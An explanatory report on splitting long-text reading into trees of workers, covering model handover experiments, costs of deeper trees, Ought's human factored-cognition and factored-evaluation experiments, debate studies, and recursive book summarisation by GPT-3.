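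| Depth of nesting | Expressions | GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro to itself | Claude Haiku 4.5 to itself | Qwen3-32B to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 3 | 105 | 100% | 98% | 76% | 49% |
| 4 | 840 | 94% | 96% | 63% | 26% |
| 5 | 830 | 93% | 96% | 62% | 25% |
| 6 | 660 | 90% | 68% | 49% | 19% |

Depth here means nesting within one message that was handed over once, so the table does not show what happens over several levels of a tree. Deeper expressions also tend to have more operations, which makes them harder regardless of depth. At the same depth, expressions that work forwards from a running result were easier than those that leave one calculation unfinished while another is completed inside it. Late clues make a similar demand, because a reader has to keep a detail in mind until its use becomes clear.

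In 71.8% of the errors, the recovered expression had too few or too many operations, and this share grew from 46% at depth 2 to 74% at depth 6. In one example, a football team scores some goals, then 3 more, then 7 more, and gives up 7. GPT-5, as the reader, left out the last step.

To decide who was at fault, Suau and colleagues gave every message to all 16 readers. They blamed the writer if no reader recovered the expression, and otherwise blamed the readers who failed. By this rule, writers caused 73.6% of 392,276 failures. Almost every failure was the writer's fault when the smallest models wrote, but readers were at fault for 96.9% of the failures on GPT-5's messages.

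The share of blame given to writers may also be too high. In both worked examples of a writer's fault, the message looks clear to a human reader. One message begins with F flower bulbs, adds 8 flowers and then E more, yet the readers consistently answered D + 8 + E, although D appears nowhere in the message. A mix-up in the experiment could produce the same pattern.

Even so, writing and reading are different skills. The pair recovered 4.4% of the expressions when Gemma-3-27B wrote and Gemini 3.1 Pro read, and 64.8% when they swapped roles. A tree built from both models should therefore use Gemini 3.1 Pro at the leaves, where the writing has to be good because the models above them can't see the text.

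Training and format both helped. Suau and colleagues trained ten open-weight models on about 3,600 examples with the same operations but different letters and numbers. All ten then wrote more recoverable messages than any untrained model, though training on an unrelated vocabulary of coloured objects gave much smaller gains. Replacing prose with a strict, lossless notation raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen3 readers to 85–88%, which was 18 to 20 points higher than with the best prose.

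The models ran with reasoning switched off, and none is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer systems would probably do better. But the writers knew exactly what they had to convey, while a leaf's worker has the harder task of also deciding what matters.

### Ways round the limit

*Question-aware reports* remove the difficulty in INDEX, because the leaf knows which fact to send. The cost is that the tree has to run again for every new question, whereas one set of general summaries can serve any number of them. And a question helps only as far as it names what matters, and the question about Osk's refusal does not mention a watch. (The experiments on whole novels, described later, compare the two kinds of report directly.)

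*Follow-up questions* let the root use details from earlier reports. If the report on chunk 38 mentions the doctor's watch, the root can query all 64 leaves about whether a watch with a cracked green face appears in their chunks. Each leaf then searches for one known object instead of any object the chunks might share, and can reply in one word.

In some problems, conversation greatly reduces the number of bits needed. Suppose Alice and Bob both know which of 1,000 characters are acquainted. Alice's chunk describes a party where all the guests know each other, and Bob's describes a boat where all the passengers are strangers. They want to know whether anyone was at both. A single message from Alice may need a number of bits proportional to the number of characters. In a conversation, she can name a guest who knows fewer than half of the remaining characters. If Bob says this guest was not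 in the boat, they can rule out everyone the guest doesn't know, since those people were not at the party. If Alice has no such guest, Bob names a passenger who knows at least half, and they rule out that passenger's acquaintances, who were not in the boat. Each exchange removes about half of the characters, so ten exchanges and roughly 200 bits are enough. For general disjointness, as we saw, no conversation reduces the communication this much.

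Each round of follow-up questions uses more time and budget, and requires someone who can still answer. In the design Ought describes, a worker who asks a question gets back a reply and a label for the answering worker's new state, and can later send another question to any earlier state. Human memory can't be saved and restored this way, so Ought suggests giving the follow-up to a different person, along with the first worker's notes. If those notes leave out the watch, the new person has to reread the chunk.

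*Pointers* keep the text itself out of the message by putting a label in its place. In Ought's example, a worker asks "What is 300 * 5019?" and puts each number in brackets, which turns it into a separate sub-message. The next worker sees only a product of two labels, say #1 and #2, and can open #1 to find 300 or pass both labels on without reading the numbers. The labels would be just as short if each number had a million digits. Similarly, a worker reading a book can see the first few sentences and a label for everything that follows.

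Ought notes that the system can in principle carry out any computation when it has pointers and subquestions, whereas HCH with fixed-length messages and no pointers is limited in the data it can handle.

In the ferryman's tree, every merging node could attach a label to each report it received, and every leaf could attach one to its chunk. With b = 4, the root's worker first reads four reports, or 400 words. It can then open one of them to read 400 words from the level below, open one of those to read another 400, and open a leaf's label to read the 600-word chunk itself. The worker therefore reads 1,800 words to reach one chunk and 3,200 to reach both watches, about a twelfth of the story.

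But the worker has to know which labels to open. If the report that covers chunk 7 mentions only a flood and a funeral, nothing in it suggests a watch, and every wrong path can mean reading another 1,400 words. The detail is no longer lost, but finding it now depends on the budget.

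## What does a deeper tree cost?

In the ferryman's story, the leaves read all 38,400 words whatever the shape of the tree. Every node except the root sends one 100-word report to one merging node, so the merging nodes read 100(N − 1) words in total. That is 6,400 words in the flat tree, 7,200 with b = 8, 8,400 with b = 4 and 12,600 in the binary tree. Going from one level of merging to six raises the total reading by only 14%.

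Merging adds relatively little reading, even for longer stories, but only when reports are short. A tree over L chunks, with b reports combined in each merge, has (L − 1)b/(b − 1) nodes below the root, which is always fewer than 2L. With 600-word chunks, merging therefore adds at most a third to the reading if reports are 100 words long, but could double it if they are 300 words long. It also matters that the tree runs only once and that each node needs only its inputs.

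### One run at current prices

In practice, the call at each node has to include the question, an explanation of the task and the format of the report, because the model retains nothing about the job between calls. If these instructions take 500 words, they add up to 63,500 words across the binary tree, far more than the story itself.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and counts a token as roughly 0.75 English words. At those rates, one question about the story costs:

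| Arrangement | Words read, without instructions | Words read, with instructions | Words written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, whole story | 38,400 | 38,900 | 100 | $0.21 |
| b = 64, h = 1 | 44,800 | 77,300 | 6,500 | $0.59 |
| b = 8, h = 2 | 45,600 | 82,100 | 7,300 | $0.63 |
| b = 4, h = 3 | 46,800 | 89,300 | 8,500 | $0.70 |
| b = 2, h = 6 | 51,000 | 114,500 | 12,700 | $0.95 |

The tree with b = 4 costs 49 cents more than one reader. About 22 cents of that pays for instructions, another 22 for writing the reports, and 4 for reading them. If every node also wrote 500 words of reasoning before its report, this tree would cost $1.84, while the cost of the single reader would rise by about a cent.

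Some providers charge more per token for long inputs, which favours splitting the story. According to *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens in short requests and $4 in requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Reading 300,000 tokens therefore costs $1.20 in one request and $0.60 in pieces. Anthropic charges the normal rate for its recent models on inputs of up to a million tokens.

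### What multiplies the cost

A question-aware tree runs again for every question, so fifty questions about the story require reading 2.34 million words with b = 4, not counting instructions. With general summaries, the nodes below the root read 46,400 words once and the root reads 400 words per question, for a total of 66,400 words.

Pham (2026), in *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis*, measured a saving of this kind on 295 questions about ten film scripts. Giving GPT-5 the whole script for every question took 12.0 million input tokens, and a pipeline that worked through chunks took 12.1 million. A tree of summaries, with the script to fall back on, took 2.1 million tokens to build and 1.2 million to answer all the questions. Accuracy was similar, at 56% for the tree, 57% for the chunked pipeline and 53% for the whole script. By these counts, the tree has used fewer tokens in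 total than either alternative by about the sixth question on each script.

Follow-up questions can multiply from level to level. Suppose every merging node sends each node directly below it one question and one follow-up, and each of these sets off a new run of everything further down. Every leaf then reads its chunk 2ʰ times, which is twice in the flat tree, 8 times with b = 4, and 64 times in the binary tree, or 2.5 million words for a story of 38,400. If the root can question the leaves directly, each round of follow-ups adds one more reading of the story at any depth. Running each node three times on the same inputs for reliability triples the work, but if each merging node has everything below it redone as a check, the work grows exponentially with depth.

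A fixed split at least limits the number of nodes. If workers make up their own subquestions, four each over six levels, they produce 4,096 leaf tasks, even if the story has only 64 chunks. Deciding how to split also takes calls. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025), a model is first asked to split each problem or declare it a unit, to be solved without splitting. It then receives the problem again, to solve it or to merge the answers from below. Each node therefore takes two calls, or 170 for a tree with 85 nodes. The paper tested the method on picking one letter from each word in a list and joining the letters. Compared with direct attempts that used a similar amount of computation, splitting began to help somewhere between 20 and 50 words and brought no benefit for shorter lists.

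### How a budget passes down the tree

In the scheme Ought describes, a worker who asks a subquestion limits how much of their own budget can be used to answer it. The reply includes the amount used, and the worker keeps the rest.

If each merging node keeps 20% of the budget it receives and divides the rest equally among the nodes below, the leaves together get 0.8ʰ of the total after h levels. That is 80% in the flat tree, 64% with b = 8, 51% with b = 4 and 26% in the binary tree. With a total of 640 minutes, each leaf has 8 minutes to read its 600 words in the flat tree but only 2.6 in the binary tree. The binary tree's root has 128 minutes to read two short reports, while a merging node just above the leaves has 1.3 minutes for the same job. For the leaves to get 80% in the binary tree, each merging node could keep only 3.7%. Dividing the budget by the amount of reading would make more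 sense, but a worker who makes up subquestions has to guess how much reading each will need.

With a fixed total, every added node also takes time from the others. Suppose all nodes share 650 minutes equally, and halving a node's time doubles its error rate. A node in the flat tree gets 10 minutes, and we can set its error rate at 1%. A node in the binary tree then gets 5.1 minutes and errs 2% of the time. The binary tree now gets the hymn right 87% of the time instead of 93%, and the count of crossings 8% instead of 28%. Under this assumption, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of nodes. (Equal shares are unrealistic for the flat tree, because nobody can read 64 reports carefully in ten minutes.)

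Using a cheaper model at the leaves saves money. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs a quarter as much as Opus 5.5, and using it for the 64 leaves lowers the price of the tree with b = 4 from $0.70 to $0.29. The experiments by Suau and colleagues are a reason for caution, since they suggest putting the best writer at the leaves. But the task at each leaf is easier when the question is narrow. In *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a lead model that never sees the text questions one reader per chunk, collects the findings and asks again. The test questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% with 2-billion-parameter readers to 84.6% with 4 billion, but only to 84.8% with 9 billion.

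### Total work and waiting time

People can work on all the leaves at once, but no level of merging can start until the level below it is finished. For example, suppose people read 200 words a minute and take five minutes to write a report.

| Arrangement | Total work | Wait with unlimited workers | Wait with eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, whole story | 197 min | 197 min | 197 min |
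| b = 64, h = 1 | 549 min | 45 min | 101 min |
| b = 8, h = 2 | 593 min | 26 min | 82 min |
| b = 4, h = 3 | 659 min | 29 min | 92 min |
| b = 2, h = 6 | 890 min | 44 min | 124 min |

Every tree takes at least 2.8 times as much work as a single reader but finishes sooner. The fastest shape is between the flat tree and the binary tree. The flat tree is slower because the person at its root has to read for 32 minutes, and the binary tree because seven people have to write their reports one after another.

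A merging worker may also have to wait for answers to subquestions. If the worker's clock keeps running during the wait, the whole tree has to finish within the root's time limit. If it stops, the worker gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and give the task to a new person when the answers arrive, so a second person has to read the same notes.

Li and colleagues measured waiting times for models on texts of up to 896,000 tokens. With one question at a time, their parallel readers took 78 seconds per question at the longest length. One model reading everything in a single pass took 185 seconds, or 375 if it reasoned before answering, and a system that read chunk by chunk while updating its notes took 876. On texts of 7,000 tokens, the single pass without reasoning was fastest, at 1.2 seconds compared with 5.3 for the parallel readers. (The parallel system also had a second,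 smaller graphics processor.)

Much of this advantage disappears when the hardware is busy. With 32 questions running at once, the parallel readers took 59 seconds per question on the longest texts, while the chunk-by-chunk system took 75. Parallel reading shortens the wait by using idle processors, and few are idle under a heavy load. Memory can also run out, and then the readers have to process all the chunks again for each round of questions. Li and colleagues' system typically used four rounds, so it could process the text four times.

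Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait to be processed in a batch, but the flat tree needs two batches in succession and the binary tree needs seven.

### Caching, selective reading and stopping early

*Caching* means storing a text that a model has already processed so that the work can be reused. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour, and 5% of the normal price for each later reading. Rereading all 64 chunks for a follow-up question then costs about 1 cent instead of 20.

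The single reader gets the same discount, which can cancel the savings from a summary tree. At these rates, storing each of Pham's film scripts for an hour and rereading it for every question would cost about as much as 1.4 million ordinary input tokens. That is less than the 2.1 million needed just to build the summary tree, provided all the questions about a script arrive within the hour.

Ought suggests another kind of caching, which saves every worker's reply and reuses it whenever the same task comes up again. A report written for one question may leave out what a similar question needs. For example, a report on chunk 7 written for the question about the hymn probably won't mention the watch. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, using short passages with several questions each. They kept the quarter of each passage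 that a model judged most necessary for one question. Accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than after deleting sentences at random, but accuracy on the other questions was no better than after random deletion, and about 3 points worse when they depended on different sentences. Later questions did benefit on a set of clinical-trial articles, so the result varies with the kind of text.

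*Selective reading* saves the work of opening unpromising branches, but it depends on summaries to identify them. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) tested a hierarchical search that showed the answering model well under 1% of each 200,000-token novel. The hierarchical search answered 55.7% of questions correctly and an ordinary search without levels answered 56.8%, a statistical tie. Both did worse than the strongest models that read the whole book.

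An extra level can even make the selection worse. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents one or two levels of index to a novel. The second level never helped on a single book, and in one set-up it cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 91% to 64%. The two-level index also kept a description of every chunk in the agent's context at all times. The paper attributes the drop to this clutter, so depth alone may not be at fault.

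In *Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), agents read one another's chunks in different orders. Answering 100 questions about novels took 31.2 million tokens. Reusing stored results reduced this to 25.6 million, and abandoning a reading order once an agent judged a chunk useless reduced it to 12.8 million. With a much smaller model, the two measures together saved only 5%. Abandoning an order early also risks missing clues, such as the watch in chunk 7, that seem useless until an agent has read other chunks. In the paper's worked example, one agent judged the same chunk useless in four reading orders but useful in a fifth, after it had read two other chunks in a particular order.

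*Stopping early* works well for the hymn. A reader who takes the chunks in order finds it after 4,200 words, and would read about half the story on average to find a fact in a random chunk. Stopping early can't help with the count of crossings, which needs every chunk. It is risky for Osk's motive, because chunk 38 contains an excuse that looks like a complete answer. It also conflicts with parallel reading, because when all 64 leaves start together, the others are already under way by the time one finds the answer.

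### Measured costs of reading in pieces

Three papers compare the cost per question of one pass with that of other methods. *Joint Enhancement of Relational Reasoning for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) used texts of 15,500 tokens, *MoDora* (2026) used semi-structured documents, and *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,708 questions about whole books. The units and models differ, so the costs are comparable only within each row.

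| Source | One pass | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| *Joint Enhancement of Relational Reasoning for Long-Context LLMs* | 17,000 tokens | 80,000 (summaries, with lookups in the text); 98,500 (agent that first builds a graph) |
| *MoDora* | $0.01 | $0.025 (tree); $0.09 (agent working in several rounds) |
| Zhang and colleagues | $0.27 | $0.10 (same model, searching and reading selectively) |

On the shorter texts, the more elaborate methods cost between 2.5 and 9 times as much as one pass. On books, selective reading was cheaper because the model, GLM-5.3, skipped most of the text. Overall accuracy fell from 74% to 69%, but it fell from 76% to 43% on one of the four sets of questions and did not fall on another.

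Skipping text does not have to lower accuracy that much. Zhang and colleagues trained a far smaller model to search and take notes, and it scored 73% on the questions where GLM-5.3 had dropped to 43%. It scored 68% overall and cost about 1 cent per question. GPT-5.5 cost about 55 cents per question whether or not it read selectively, but its accuracy fell from 57% to 13% when it did.

Using more tokens for cooperation between agents has also had mixed results. Even after its savings, Tree of Agents used 25% more tokens on questions about novels than a simple chain, in which each agent reads one chunk and passes a message to the next. Their accuracy was about the same, at 47% for Tree of Agents and 48% for the chain. On detective stories, Yu and colleagues found that Tree of Agents used more than twice as many tokens as the chain but answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 31%.

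## What happened when people read a text in pieces?

Between late 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought ran three rounds of experiments in which people split up a reading task, along with a side experiment on maths puzzles. The first two rounds mostly taught Ought how to run such experiments, and only the third produced accuracy figures.

### SAT passages, 90 seconds at a time

In the first round, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. They used Mosaic, Ought's web app with the time allowances and character limits described earlier. Each participant saw one task at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The app assigned the tasks. Ought had first planned for a person to do this, but it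 proved too difficult.

One person answers such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. When the participants split it among themselves, it took at least one to two hours, or at least six times as long, so they finished only a few of the questions they started. If several people were working during those hours, the total work was greater than that. The calculation for the ferryman's story gave only 2.8 to 4.5 times as much work as a single reader, but it left out the work of deciding how to divide the story, which Mosaic's participants had to do for each question. They also hadn't settled whether someone with time left over should use it or hand it back.

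The 90-second limit forced people to split the work, but someone who reads 200 words a minute would spend the full 90 seconds reading 300 words, with no time left to think. Ought decided that the rush might be making the problem harder than necessary and came to prefer message limits, such as 400 characters (roughly 70 words) in and out of each task. Message limits let participants think for as long as they like while keeping them from seeing the whole passage.

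Ought also added *oracles*, participants who have an unlimited budget and know the full background. An oracle answers the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, so the other participants don't have to work through the subtrees below them. In the ferryman's story, an oracle might describe the river's condition in chunk 39, which any reader could do, and leave the others to connect the two watches. This saves hours of work, but the result depends on the assumption that ordinary workers would have got the skipped subtrees right.

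Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Ten minutes each on a maths puzzle

The side experiment, called Relay, ran during the same months. A programmer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and code. They then passed their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of it. Relay was a chain rather than a tree, but it tested the same kind of handover. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

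One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, so some chains may have failed only because too few people joined them. The longest chain failed despite having 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. A mistake in a single line of code remained through to the last player. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes.

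A participant who commented on the write-up remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on problems like these. They did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone, and Ought noted that some players couldn't have solved the problems in any format.

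### An honest expert and a malicious one

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to build answers in pieces to asking them to check answers in pieces, which it called *factored evaluation*. It did this partly because of the size of the trees in the first round, and partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, people don't need to reproduce that ability by splitting up the work, as long as someone can tell good answers from bad ones.

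Ought's *What we do and why* describes a set-up in which a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, or a little over 100 words. Two experts had read the whole review and offered different answers. One was honest, and the other was trying to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could lie about the wording at a given place in the review, so quotes were the only evidence the judge could rely on.

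The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge decided which of the two answers was honest, again after asking up to six questions. The process stopped only where a judge chose without asking anything. If every judge used all six questions for three levels, one album review would need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges.

The trees did become unmanageably large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on one tree for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 separate assignments, without answering the root question. Ought responded with a rule called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path down the tree to explore, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. With three levels of subquestions, this reduces the number of judges from 259 to 4.

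The rule makes trees finish, but a correct answer then shows only that the judges handled the branch the experts picked, not that they would have avoided mistakes on other branches. The experts also have to recognise the source of the disagreement, which is feasible for two people who have both read an album review but would be harder if neither understood the whole subject.

A single misreading by a judge could let the malicious expert win, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote.

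Ought had also hoped that people playing to win would find good ways of questioning the experts. Mostly they didn't, and the tactics they did find were too specific to album reviews. Participants and staff proposed several general strategies, such as always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between them. Ought thought none of these was enough on its own, and said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably. It decided to design strategies in-house and test them on much smaller trees.

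### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought published the third round in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined the argument. Judges who saw only one step of the argument estimated the probability that its claim was true.

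Ought made three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw the claim with no evidence. At depth 1, they saw the claim and quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judges decided whether quotes supported a subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. Depth here counts layers of argument, so even the depth-2 trees have only one level of merging (h = 1).

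At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their probabilities by taking a chosen percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if this figure was above a threshold, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. This *weakest-link rule* suits an experimenter who, like Ought, worries most about accepting false claims. However, wrongly rejecting one step is enough to reject a sound argument, just as one wrong count makes the total of river crossings wrong.

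Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees:

| Depth | Judgments | Percentile used | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 826 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 344 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 1,552 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The claims at depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, the number of trees before Ought set aside two that had too few judgments.)

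The accuracy figures look better than they should, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. It picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping over 80% of the accepted claims true. The judges at depth 0, in the first row, had no evidence and were right about 20 of 51 claims when they had to pick true or false. The chosen settings still gave them an accuracy of 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. At depth 2, other settings gave much lower accuracy, such as 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%.

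The results also don't show that a second layer helps. At depth 2, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1, and Ought could not distinguish the results at the two depths. Judges of the main claim could also read up to 600 characters at depth 2, compared with 400 at depth 1, so the extra text might explain even this small difference.

Judges who saw a single step could still sometimes find the weak point in a bad argument. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its ratings, 9 of the 25 false claims rested on at least one step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims.

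But they disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Most steps received an average above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. This is probably why the best settings at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest judgment. Seven or eight people judged a typical step, so in effect the most sceptical of them decided whether it passed.

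### Corrections that would not fit

The mistaken claim that a film's activists were in high school, which rested on the words "kids" and "brats", shows how a message limit can favour a misleading quote. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. For a false claim S, a short quote q and the full review t,

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The rest of the review corrects the misleading quote, but the second expert had to counter it with a quote of no more than 200 characters, or about 35 words. In some trees 300 characters would have been enough, but in others the relevant remarks were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quote could convey them.

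Another problem was that the second expert could only quote. For the film banned in China, nothing linked the reviewer's pleasure to the film's politics. An expert could easily state that this link was missing, but could not show it with a quote from the review. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of its settings and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. It proposed letting the second expert make claims as well.

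True claims could be rejected when the evidence for them was spread over several sentences. One review describes a woman named Ruth who puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole praises the film, though no single sentence does. The menacing river raised the same difficulty. Ought examined 12 wrongly rejected claims and found that ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of them, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to 8.

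### Later experiments with people

Later researchers who tested people on hidden texts mostly used debates, in which the judge sees the whole exchange rather than one step. The early results were poor. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave people one argument for each of two answers to a QuALITY question, which did not improve their accuracy. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, but crowdworkers with limited time to read the passage still did no better than others who saw no arguments.

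A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges. They kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a debater could not settle a question with one quote. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer (p = 0.04). This may be because the debaters could explain what a quote meant in context, which Ought's second expert was not allowed to do.

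*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Experiments with people are hard to scale up because a person remembers a story after answering one question about it. No human judge in the study could see a second question on the same story, so only 200 questions were usable. Ought had the same trouble with its film reviews. It had few participants, and many of them judged several steps of one tree. Ought had to ask them whether they had already learned too much and discard their judgments if so. Researchers can reuse models on the same story without this problem.

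*Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) tested the separate skills that a tree requires by recruiting 40 people online to split questions, answer simple ones and merge the answers. They merged correctly 97.3% of the time, in 9 seconds on average. But when asked whether a question was simple or complex, they were right only 67.9% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. People who can't tell that a question needs splitting will sometimes answer it whole when they should delegate. Splitting wouldn't have saved time either, since answering a simple question took 139 seconds on average and answering a complex one directly took 97. The high score for merging probably doesn't carry over to stories, because joining two short facts is much easier than deciding which of several reports to believe.

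### Did splitting fail, or only these trees?

After the third round, Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and expected a depth-5 tree to judge a wider range of claims reliably. It never ran that test. When Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether this was the final update, since the experiments did not seem very conclusive. It was close to final, as Ought had ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019. Ought went on to build Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters.

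Rohin Shah, who summarised the film-review experiment for the Alignment Newsletter, advised against reading too much into the low accuracy at depth 2. Film reviews might be an unusually murky subject, and the method could do better where answers are clearer. This is plausible because many of the errors involved irony, tone or ambiguous claims. The SAT questions did have clear answers, but the participants ran out of time, so that round doesn't show whether the method works better on such questions.

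Ought came to a similar view. In its August 2022 *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, staff recalled that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether they should have simplified the task further or whether the method didn't work. The findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task.

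Inexperience is another possible explanation. Relay players typically needed several attempts to learn to leave the problem in good order for the next person instead of getting as far as they could. Practice might have helped a great deal, but nobody has measured how much. Ought did not publish results showing that accuracy rose or time fell as a team gained experience.

Ordinary working life gives some reason to think the difficulty goes deeper. Companies have a strong incentive to divide work well, yet people on a project still spend much of their time explaining their parts to one another, because a problem in one part often has its best solution in another. Office workers' rival interests and careers may explain part of this, and copies of a single AI model would not have them, but the volunteers in Mosaic and Relay had a common goal and still struggled. Copies of a model would have a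 more important advantage, which is that a procedure that works for one is available to all of them at once, while every new person has to learn how to split work and write useful notes. Someone would still have to find that procedure, which Ought's participants did not manage to do.

The case for larger trees depends on the individual steps getting easier. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that splitting a task is useful only if people find each subtask easier to judge correctly than the whole. It leaves open whether this holds for research on aligning AI, where some subtasks will remain judgement calls on which experts disagree. Many steps in the film-review trees were still hard because judges had to weigh the exact wording of a claim against conflicting quotes.

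Judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims (42%) with depth-2 trees, which had 4.2 steps on average. If the steps passed or failed independently, judges passed each sound step 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument with 20 sound steps would pass the weakest-link rule only 1.5% of the time. To match the 42% from the small trees, the steps would have to become easy enough that judges passed about 96% of the sound ones and were no more likely to pass unsound ones.

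## What happened when models summarised whole novels level by level?

Ought's trees needed a new person for almost every step, and some trees never reached an answer. In 2021, less than two years after Ought stopped, Wu and colleagues put a language model at every node and used the tree to summarise entire books. Paul Christiano, who had proposed HCH, was one of the team's two managers. The team wanted to know whether people can train a model to do a job that takes too long to check. Summarising a novel is such a job, because people have to read the novel before they can judge the summary.

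### About 225 summaries for one book

A program cut each book into chunks. GPT-3, which the team had trained further for this purpose, summarised the chunks and then summarised the summaries. A typical tree had three levels of merging:

| Level | Nodes per book | What each node reads | Report limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First merging level | about 20 | 10 to 13 reports | 192 tokens |
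| Second merging level | about 3 | up to 8 reports | 384 tokens |
| Root | 1 | the reports that remain | 384 tokens |

(The "about 3" follows from the other figures. A few trees had a fourth level.)

For a book of 120,000 tokens, the final summary could be at most 0.3% of the book's length. Summaries of individual passages were about a fifth as long as the passages, and summaries at the first merging level were between a seventh and a ninth as long as their input. The program chose partly at random where to divide the text, and changing only those divisions produced noticeably different summaries.

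Paid labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of summaries the model had written, and reinforcement learning trained it to write the kind they preferred. The same model wrote the summaries at every level.

The tree made this training practical. A labeller took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. A leaf took about 2.5 minutes to read and another 4 to summarise. The labour that produced 100,000 labels on single tasks would have produced at most 2,000 whole-book summaries.

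The method saves time because a person labels one node while the model does all the others. If people did the entire tree by hand, the 200 leaves alone would take about 22 hours, whereas one person could read and summarise the book in 13.

### Forty books from 2020

For the main test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

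The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Its summaries were much worse than the human ones on average and often read like lists of events.

The labellers complained most often that the model mixed up characters and their relationships. One summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, rated 3, says that the narrator's brother Buzz died of a heroin overdose, and later that Nana did. The labeller's summary has only one brother, Nana. Presumably the two names reached the merging nodes in separate reports, with no indication that they belonged to the same person.

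Another summary, of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, never mentioned that he had been president. Even so, non-fiction was easier to summarise than fiction: all six non-fiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings.

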